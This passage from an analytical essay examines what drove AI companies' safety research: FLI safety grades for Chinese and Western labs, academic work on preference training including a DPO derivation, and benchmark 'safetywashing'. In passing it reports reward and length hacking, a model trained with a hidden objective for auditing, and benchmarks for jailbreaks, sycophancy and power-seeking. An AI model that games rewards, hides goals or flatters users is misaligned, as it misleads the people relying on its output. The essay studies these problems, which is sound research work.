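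Chinese companies also have fewer chips. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful ones in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Nearly every AI researcher the Lawfare writers met in China complained of the shortage. It limits safety evaluation as well as training, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The shortage may explain why a Chinese lab runs fewer tests or avoids alignment experiments that need many chips, but it doesn't explain the lack of a published framework, because a few people can write one without any chips.

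Some Chinese safety work is hard for outsiders to find. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, tested DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in 2025 but made most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A search for results tied to particular models, like the one SemiAnalysis did, would miss most of these tests. Reviewers who rely on English may also overlook documents in Chinese. The Future of Life Institute tried to reduce this bias by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and sending every company a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply. Z.ai did, but it still had no framework for the reviewers to grade, and language cannot be the main reason for that.

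### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Western companies without a safety-minded founding group are a useful second comparison, because Chinese law does not shape how they run their main products. One is Meta, which was a social media company long before it sold AI models. Another is Mistral, whose leaders play down and sometimes dismiss the risks of frontier AI, according to the index's reviewers.

xAI fits less well. Elon Musk had warned about dangerous AI for years before he founded the company in 2023, and he had helped start OpenAI partly because of that worry. Yet xAI had only two or three safety staff by Olson's count.

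The table gives the Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3 and averages six categories, four of which appear here.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
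| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies' grades average 0.74. Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, and the three leading labs, which had safety-minded founders or early staff, average 2.32. Outside those three labs, a company's country makes almost no difference to its grade, but having safety-minded people there early on seems to make a large one. Money doesn't obviously explain the gap, because Meta could easily afford a bigger safety programme than Anthropic's.

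Nine companies are too few to prove this, and the grading favours some of them. The index has a category for existential safety, which is about controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Labs founded out of fear of such systems are likely to do well in it. The reviewers also relied mostly on public documents, which favours companies that publish a lot.

The category grades are better evidence about product demand than the overall scores are. "Current harms" covers how models behave on safety tests, along with privacy, reported incidents and military use, and much of this matters to customers. Z.ai and Alibaba come within a third of a grade of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in that category, but they fail on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. This is roughly what we would expect if product demand were driving their safety work.

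Meta and xAI serve enormous numbers of users but do not show the same pattern. Both score below Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms and above them on risk assessment and frameworks. Chinese companies may do better on content because their government tests it, while Meta and xAI may publish frameworks because American and European rules are approaching. If so, regulation explains more of the Chinese pattern than customers do.

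There are two reasons to treat this comparison with caution. First, Meta and xAI lost marks over particular scandals, including sexualised images of minors that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced and a $375 million jury finding about children's safety on Meta's services. Second, DeepSeek works under the same Chinese rules as Z.ai and Alibaba but performed poorly on the safety tests. Mistral is based in the European Union and has no framework, so local regulation does not always lead a developer to adopt one.

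Publishing a framework also requires little commitment. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and described its risk thresholds as effectively non-binding. Meta's document earned praise for its threat analysis, but it gives the board no power over releases. Both companies could produce such documents for lawmakers and the press without building a research programme on the scale of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

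### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Between the December 2025 index and the July 2026 one, DeepSeek and xAI fell from a D to an F and Z.ai fell from a D to a D-. Alibaba stayed at D-, and Meta rose from a D to a D+. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst possible grades for existential safety in December, and the July grades were no better.

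The July index used evidence only up to June 3, and several Chinese companies did more after that. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it published the model's scores on two tests of cyberattack skills. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence and that DeepSeek was working against reward hacking by agents. DeepSeek's outside assessment followed in November.

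Z.ai gave up little by waiting. Interconnects noted on launch day that GLM-5.3 was already available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service, so during those two weeks anyone who wanted the model had to use it through Z.ai. The delay gave the public some protection and may also have helped sales. According to CAISI, Z.ai had also become the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, in January 2026, and was planning a second listing in Shanghai. It therefore had new investors to reassure.

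The growing power of Chinese models is another plausible cause. A company has little reason to test whether its model can help with a cyberattack if the model is too weak to help much, and until recently Chinese developers could claim this more credibly than American ones. Part of the earlier gap in safety testing may therefore have been a delay, and Chinese companies may come to resemble American ones as their models improve. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were still below those of the best open-weight and closed models.

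The authorities' priorities are changing too. By September 2026 China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and biological risks, according to another headline from Concordia AI. The government may also treat some open-weight models more strictly, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Chinese companies have good reason to prepare for such rules, as Western companies did with their frameworks.

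ByteDance's new department is the clearest break with the earlier pattern. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that the company promised a long-term investment in safety and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide. OpenAI's alignment team was about that size in 2020, when OpenAI was a much smaller company than ByteDance is now. The timing fits poorly with the claim that selling chatbots leads companies to build safety teams. Chinese developers were using RLHF within a year of ChatGPT's release, but if Yicai Global is right, none of their frontier labs created a dedicated alignment department for almost four years. Customer demand was enough to spread RLHF, and ordinary product teams could apply it.

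The conviction explanation accounts for that delay better, since it predicts that companies without worried founders will do little safety work beyond what their products need. It fits xAI less well, because the company had hardly any safety staff despite its founder's public fears about AI. Researchers' beliefs may matter more than the founder's. The researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic were numerous and hard to replace, so they could insist on safety work in a way that a handful of xAI employees could not.

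Customer demand could matter more in future under ByteDance's plans. The department will focus partly on agents, and a business that lets an agent send payments or change files has a direct interest in keeping the agent within its instructions. Scrutiny of agents was growing in China and the United States when AsiaOne reported the hiring, so ByteDance also had reputational and regulatory reasons for this work.

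## Academic research on preference training after ChatGPT

Universities do not sell chatbots, but the commercial success of chatbots could still influence what academics study. Reviewers need less persuading that a method matters when millions of people use a product built with it, and students who know the method find jobs more easily. Companies may also release models and data that make the method cheaper to study. However, academics might have taken up preference training after ChatGPT simply because it had become feasible for university groups.

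### How much the literature grew

No bibliometric study seems to give a yearly count of papers on RLHF or preference optimization. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest figure. It sorted more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by topic and found that papers on "preference alignment" had passed 200 a year by 2025. Its collection is smaller for 2025 than for 2024, although the conferences were growing, so it probably omits some 2025 papers and the true number is likely higher.

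Two studies give yearly figures for safety research as a whole. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted keywords in papers from five conferences, four of which Silva and Oduro also covered.

| Year | All papers (Silva and Oduro) | Safety papers (Silva and Oduro) | Language models (Khanbayov and Kurban) | Mechanistic interpretability (Khanbayov and Kurban) |
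|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | Under 340 | Not given |
| 2021 | 8,302 | 126 for 2021 and 2022 together | Under 340 | Not given |
| 2022 | 8,633 | See 2021 | Under 340 | Not given |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 944 | 13 |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | Not given | 27 |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 3,720 | 100 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew eightfold, while papers on language models grew fourfold and the total number of machine learning papers nearly doubled. Papers on AI ethics, such as work on discrimination and privacy, grew at roughly the same rate as the total.

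Preference training accounts for less of this growth than one might expect. Silva and Oduro found 398 safety papers on alignment training over the six years, compared with 761 on interpretability and 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

ICLR (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted 5,357 papers, 45% more than the year before. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counted 503 papers there on alignment, RLHF or preference optimization in language models, 415 on interpretability and 225 on safety or jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). This one conference therefore had more papers on preference training in a single year than Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences over six years.

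Some of that difference is growth, but much probably comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro kept a paper only if safety was at least as important as its other goals, whereas the blog counted any paper that showed signs of the topic. If both counts are roughly right, most academic work on preference training is not presented as safety research. Neither count is very precise. The blog's categories overlap, and when Silva and Oduro had a second model judge whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, its agreement with the first was only moderate after correction for chance.

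Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that RLHF may also have produced a new wave of research on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning papers at the five conferences rose from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so the share of papers on reinforcement learning only rose from 5.6% to 6.1%. RLHF may have replaced other work on reinforcement learning without adding much to that share.

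### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023 a group at Stanford found a way to do preference training without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same goal as RLHF. Leaving out InstructGPT's extra term for ordinary text, RLHF tries to maximize, for each prompt x,

average[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

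over the answers y that the model gives. As before, r is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. The model that does best on this measure has a known formula:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model thus takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of answers with high rewards. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is correct because the quantity to maximize equals β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(π(y|x)/π\*(y|x)). That average is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are the same.

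Nobody can use the formula directly, because computing Z(x) means adding up a term for every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. The remaining terms involve only the language model and its starting version. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on people's choices by minimizing

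loss = −average[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

where y⁺ is again the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and a labeller has again preferred the short explanation of the moon landing to the list of further questions. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the explanation 1,000 times as likely as before and the list one-thousandth as likely, the difference inside σ becomes 0.1 × (6.9 + 6.9), or about 1.38. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is then 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22. For answers of 100 tokens, this requires an average change of only about 7% in each token's probability.

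Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, with a larger adjustment when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much cheaper than RLHF with PPO, in which a developer trains several models and has one of them write new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the model, a fixed copy of its starting version and a file of comparisons, which can be a published one. The training code resembles that for an ordinary classifier. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO training as more stable, which matters to a group that cannot afford many failed runs.

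Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3. Their method controlled the sentiment of a model's text better than PPO, and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

A model trained on a fixed file of comparisons gets no feedback on the new kinds of answers it learns to give. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017 with *Pong*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, derives a formal gap between methods that collect new comparisons during training and methods that do not. Most universities cannot keep collecting comparisons the way a company with labellers on contract can.

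### Models, data and judges from companies

The new method was useful to academics only because they could get models and comparisons, many of which came from companies. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, on answers from Anthropic's public preference data, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge the results. Kim worked at both the South Korean internet company Naver and KAIST, the university where Seo worked.

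Open-weight models became more common in this research as they improved. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of post-training papers, found that the use of open-weight models rose from 12.2% in 2023 to 25.0% in 2025, while researchers relied much less on models available only through a company's API. Over the same period, the use of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) rose from 48.9% to 61.1%.

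Public data reduced the cost even more. Lambert writes that collecting good human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Anthropic's public collection of about 161,000 preferred answers is free to download. Other groups avoided human labellers altogether. UltraFeedback, for example, contains 64,000 items with feedback written by GPT-4.

Companies also influence academics through their reputation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. After dividing credit among co-authors, it found 119,845 citations to 1,527 company papers and 78,858 to 3,578 university papers, or about 78 citations per company paper and 22 per university paper. Academics who want their papers to be read and cited therefore have good reason to build on company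 research. The gap may also reflect the companies' better equipment or the quality of their work.

The evidence on funding and jobs is weaker. Silva and Oduro argue that the companies' safety frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and that these tests affect which research gets funded and published. This is plausible, but they measured papers rather than grants. Doctoral students hoping to join a lab have an obvious reason to learn its methods, but nobody seems to have measured how many chose preference training for that reason.

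### Longer answers, higher scores

Academics also needed a cheap way to tell whether their training had worked. OpenAI had paid labellers to judge InstructGPT, but by 2024 a university group could use automatic tests such as AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with another model's. A public leaderboard ranks the results. These tests are meant to predict which answers people would prefer, which chatbot companies also want to know.

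People and AI judges both tend to prefer longer answers. Kim and Seo tested how much a model could gain by exploiting this preference. They rewarded it with one point for every 100 words, so a 600-word answer earned six points whether or not it addressed the question. As an independent check, they had a stronger reward model score the trained model's replies to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. These scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily, while the answers kept earning more points for length. Earlier researchers had obtained better results from rewarding length, but they had stopped after at most 400 steps.

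Kim and Seo then multiplied the length reward by a penalty for repetition and a measure of relevance to the question. The stronger reward model's scores now tended to rise with the formula's, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, where 1 would mean they always rose together. For factual questions, the final version replaced the length reward with a comparison to a reference answer. On AlpacaEval and two other tests judged by GPT-4, models trained with this formula were competitive with models trained using some of the best public reward models.

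The formula used no human comparisons, so a research group could do well on tests of "alignment" without learning anything new about what people want. The scores in the direct evidence on length came from a reward model, so they do not show how many places a model could gain on the leaderboard by giving longer answers.

Researchers have since studied the problem in its own right. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* draws on more than 50 papers and lists "length hacking" among the predictable failures of preference training. Another common measure is how often a reward model agrees with recorded preferences. *Lecture 8*, part of the teaching material on the website of Lambert's book, calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because a reward model that predicts preferences well may still train a worse language model. When many groups compete on such measures, they end up studying the measures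 as well as the models.

### Is this safety research?

People who count preference training as safety research point out that it gives developers more control over what a model does. Rafailov and colleagues described the selection of desired behaviour as crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". Their method works the same way whatever the comparisons are about, so if labellers prefer a polite refusal over instructions for making a poison, it trains the model to refuse. Strauss and colleagues classify research on training models with human or AI feedback as alignment, and count it among their safety and reliability papers.

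Critics reply that most of the comparisons have little to do with danger. Rafailov and colleagues mentioned safety, but they tested summaries, dialogue and the sentiment of film reviews. Kim and Seo opened by describing their subject as aligning models with "human values like helpfulness". Helpfulness is a reasonable goal for a chatbot, but any company wants its product to be helpful. Jessica Dai made much the same complaint about the labs in 2023.

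The word "alignment" had a broader meaning in earlier academic work. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviewed a literature that began to grow around 2015 and consists largely of techniques and proposals for thinking about the problem. Reviewing it required considering what it means for a machine to have values at all. Researchers can use the same word for work that raises a model's score on the AlpacaEval benchmark without considering this question.

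There is some evidence that the newer literature neglects a basic practice of safety engineering, testing a system under the worst conditions it might meet. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined a sample of alignment papers and found that none of the papers on RLHF did this. None of the papers on mechanistic interpretability did either, and few people regard that field as product development, so the omission seems to be common in machine learning research more generally.

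Silva and Oduro object that research is classed as safety or ethics according to who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. Some papers, for example, found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training itself, harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethical problem rather than a safety problem. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier study had labelled as safety research, Silva and Oduro's first screening put only 27% in the same category. Estimates of how fast safety research has grown therefore depend heavily on whose classification is used.

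Under the definitions used here, training a model to be helpful is alignment, but it is safety research only if it is meant to prevent accidents or misuse. Many papers on preference training would therefore count as alignment but not as safety research. The method they improve can still be useful to safety researchers.

### Product demand or tractable methods

Safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. This timing fits both explanations, because by then academics had seen ChatGPT succeed and could also use Llama 2 and direct preference optimization, both released in 2023.

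Interpretability is a better test, because it had little commercial value in these years but anyone with an open-weight model could study it. Silva and Oduro found almost twice as many interpretability papers as papers on alignment training, and the keyword count for mechanistic interpretability grew nearly eightfold in two years. If product success had been the main influence, interpretability should have lagged behind preference training. These findings favour the view that academics follow methods they have the resources to use.

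Products seem to have influenced the balance of topics. Research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, defending and constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro link this to the spread of chatbots. The 2020 percentages come from only 34 papers. Work on understanding models still grew from about 19 papers to more than 400, so the newer topics did not replace it.

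Academics also left RLHF quickly when easier methods appeared. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang et al., 2026) analysed papers popular on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In mid-2024, about 25% of the papers on reinforcement learning mentioned RLHF. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had used to train its reasoning models, and rewards that a program can check were also becoming more common. Popular papers are only about 2 to 3% of new preprints and favour fashionable topics. Still, the change is hard to attribute to a lasting concern with human preferences. It brought academics closer to the companies' newest products, but checking a mathematical answer by computer is also much cheaper than paying someone to compare essays.

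Academics left the collection of human preference data to companies. Lambert describes the process as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released fully open human preference data. If academics had mainly wanted to contribute to products, better data would have been an obvious place to start, but they published a great deal on loss functions and on making do with less data. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) covers 3 papers on data-efficient post-training from 2022, 31 from 2023 and 158 from 2024.

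Affordability does not fully explain which topics researchers published on. A small open-weight model is enough to make a model organism of misalignment, yet Silva and Oduro found only three papers on model organisms. Researchers may have published more of that work as preprints or on company websites, which the study did not cover.

The surge in academic research only weakly supports the product-demand explanation. It came after the labs had built and paid for their safety teams, so it cannot show why they did so. It does suggest that commercial success can spread a method well beyond the companies that sell it, largely because those companies release models and data that make it cheap to study. This happened within about two years, whereas Byrski and colleagues found no effect of a larger drug market on the underlying biomedical research over a decade. Academic research also influenced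 model developers. Direct preference optimization came from a university, and the developers of Tülu 3 later adopted it.

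## The worry that only saleable safety work grew

Even if customers had nothing to do with founding the safety teams, they may still have decided what those teams studied. Safety research could then have grown quickly overall while the parts nobody pays for did not grow, and total staff or paper counts would not show the difference.

### What three labs published between 2022 and 2024

Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They counted papers that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse and that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. They sorted the 80 papers into nine areas and listed two more in which they found none. For each area, they judged what a company would gain from the research and predicted whether the three companies would do more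 of it.

| Area | Papers | Share | Would it make products more useful? | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% | Yes, and quickly for methods such as RLHF | Stays well studied |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirectly | Stays well studied |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Yes, in high-stakes uses | Stays well studied |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | 11% | A little, as a by-product | Stays well studied |
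| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | It might make agents less useful | Grows somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Yes, greatly | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Not soon | Stays neglected |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Hardly | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Hardly | Stays neglected |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Yes, as agents spread | Stays neglected |
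| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% | Only by letting companies use riskier models | Grows somewhat |

The first row supports the worry, since the labs wrote most about the area with the largest and quickest benefit to products. The other rows support it less. Interpretability came second, although it helped products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought its values and history might explain this better than incentives that all companies share. Research on honesty would reduce made-up answers, which customers dislike, but the labs published only three papers on it. They may have kept some of that work private because competitors could use it.

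The 39% also includes research that no company could have sold. One example is debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges which is right. Another is the Superalignment team's research on weak models supervising stronger ones. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were ready to use, but they did not count such methods separately.

Readers on LessWrong disputed the counts. In the post *IAPS*, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. Arthur Conmy, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, commented that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He also thought the human feedback category included almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. Delaney replied that the missing papers didn't have the right words in their titles and weren't linked on the company's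 website, and that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other labs.

Conmy listed seven missing items, including two blog posts and two papers that count only under a broad definition of interpretability. Adding all seven would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% and lower human feedback from 39% to 36%. The order would stay the same, but the gap would shrink by more than half. Missing papers affect the figures for small areas even more, and one more paper would double the figure for model organisms.

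### How the forecast held up

Delaney and colleagues expected the three areas to stay neglected for different reasons. A company that deliberately trains a deceptive model may alarm the public and give lawmakers evidence for new rules. It also creates a record that it knew of the danger, which could count against it in a negligence case. Multi-agent safety is about harm from interactions between AI systems, such as pricing programs that collude against customers. When several companies' systems cause harm together, blame is hard to assign, so each company has less reason to prevent it. Safety by design means developing other kinds of AI systems whose safety would be easier to prove or check than that of today's neural networks. That would take years, and the first results might be less capable than existing products.

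A full score would need the same search repeated for the period since July 2024, but there is some evidence on each area.

The forecast was least accurate about model organisms. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue it against their company's incentives. Elsewhere the area seems to have stayed small, judging by the three conference papers that Silva and Oduro found.

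The forecast about multi-agent safety held at first. Strauss and colleagues, whose data run to March 2025, found that research on agent safety was notably absent from company papers, although agent products were booming. The neglect was no longer complete by December 2025, when Google DeepMind researchers published *Distributional AGI Safety*, about dangers from many agents working together.

The prediction about safety by design seems to have held up best. The labs still build their models from neural networks. Agent foundations, a branch of safety by design that tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization mathematically, fell from 18% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample in 2020 to 1% in 2025.

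Incentives therefore predicted reasonably well what the labs would leave alone. Anthropic was the main exception, since a company that chose its topics by what would sell would be unlikely to have chosen this one. The forecast was also based on more than incentives. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked why control was not on the list of neglected areas, given that the labs had published nothing on it and had little to gain. Delaney and colleagues expected the labs to take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked, which assumes that the labs care about more than profit.

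### Harms from products already in use

Strauss and colleagues found that AI labs rarely publish on the harm their products do, though one might expect them to study it if products drove safety research. They compared 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects where AI in everyday use could do serious harm, and only 4% of the companies' papers matched.

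That 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those on making models more capable. It amounts to 67 of 1,527 papers, after Strauss and colleagues divided credit among co-authors. Only 255 of the companies' papers were about safety. If the companies' papers on each subject were about safety as often as papers on that subject in the whole sample, about 32 of the 255, or one in eight, would deal with these subjects. That share is still small, but it is about three times the 4%.

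The universities did only slightly better, at 6% of their papers. The table shows which subjects account for the difference, and gives each group's papers as both a count and a share of that group's total.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
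| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Audits, disclosure and testing standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to what companies stand to lose. A company that studies its product's harms may discover something that puts off customers or leads to stricter rules. Its records of how people use the product could reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, any of which could end up in court. AI developers already faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and Character.AI was being sued over chatbots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. None of the papers in the sample studied addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

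This motive is plausible, but it does not easily explain the low university figure, because professors have no product to protect. Strauss and colleagues say academics lack the data, since only the companies can see what millions of users ask, how the models respond and what goes wrong. They propose giving outside researchers protected access to these records, with legal immunity for companies that share them. Access would also test their explanation, because if academics who had it still wrote little about addiction or misinformation, lack of data would not have been the main obstacle.

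Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, but only about a third as large a share to misinformation. The narrow definition of demand explains this difference well. Customers will pay more for a model that invents fewer facts, but nobody pays extra for one that is less useful to someone else's propaganda campaign. Demand encourages companies to fix the faults that users notice and dislike, and many of the harms that products cause are not among those faults.

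Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes from future AI at the expense of present harms. If they are right, researchers' convictions, as well as commerce, helped to draw the labs away from everyday harms. Delaney and colleagues worried instead that research on future dangers would be neglected. Both kinds of research could be neglected, since neither does much to improve a product this year.

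Published papers are a poor guide to how much AI companies study their products' harms. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although AI companies use both widely. They excluded the safety documents that companies release with new models, and their data appear to omit the InstructGPT paper. Their keyword search for medicine used terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. The 4% figure probably understates how much the companies study these harms, but outsiders cannot check what the companies find.

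### Safety tests that measure capability

A lab might also publish more and more safety results without making its models any safer than they would have become anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by testing whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

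They began with 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and ran them on 26 chat models. After putting the tests on a common scale, they looked for the weighted combination on which the models differed most. If B(i, j) is model i's adjusted score on test j and w(j) is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

C(i) = w(1)B(i, 1) + w(2)B(i, 2) + … + w(12)B(i, 12)

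This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. It ranged from −7.56 for a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen to 4.85 for a large model from Mistral.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The rank correlation between the two lists is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / m(m² − 1)

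where m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, assuming no ties. Suppose there are five models, and the safety ranking matches the capability ranking except that the top two have changed places. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A perfect match gives 100%, and a completely reversed order gives −100%.

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly therefore gives a developer little information that an ability test would not. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low.

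| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
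| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
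| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied rose closely with capability, including those that measure human preferences, such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. They set out an argument that these preference tests measure "business alignment", because the preferences concern tasks such as summarizing and completing code. Human feedback was also the labs' largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, so much of the published safety research may have aimed at something companies would have improved anyway.

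Small choices in how to measure a property can decide whether the result tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds two quantities together. For questions that are simply right or wrong,

Brier score = average[(p − c)²] + average[p(1 − p)]

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower is better. Take one model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time, and another that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.21 for the weaker model and about 0.05 for the stronger one. A company could report this as a large improvement in calibration when the model had only become more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation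 of 95.5% with accuracy, whereas a measure based on the first term alone had one of 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues cited Google DeepMind, which had reported a version of the BBQ bias test as a safety result for its Gemma models. In that version, the question contains enough information to settle the answer, so it mostly tests reading comprehension. Its correlation with capability was 76.8%. The test's designers had included it only for comparison with the ambiguous questions.

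### What a correlation cannot show

A bad benchmark can also have a low correlation. A test that assigned scores at random, for example, would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing. Ren and colleagues say their method does not judge a benchmark's quality. WMDP's correlation is strongly negative because the benchmark tests scientific knowledge and lowers a model's score for each right answer.

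A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capabilities. Hospitals need models that avoid medical misconceptions, whether the improvement comes from safety training or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues argue that if a problem will go away as models get larger, safety researchers would do better to work on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy.

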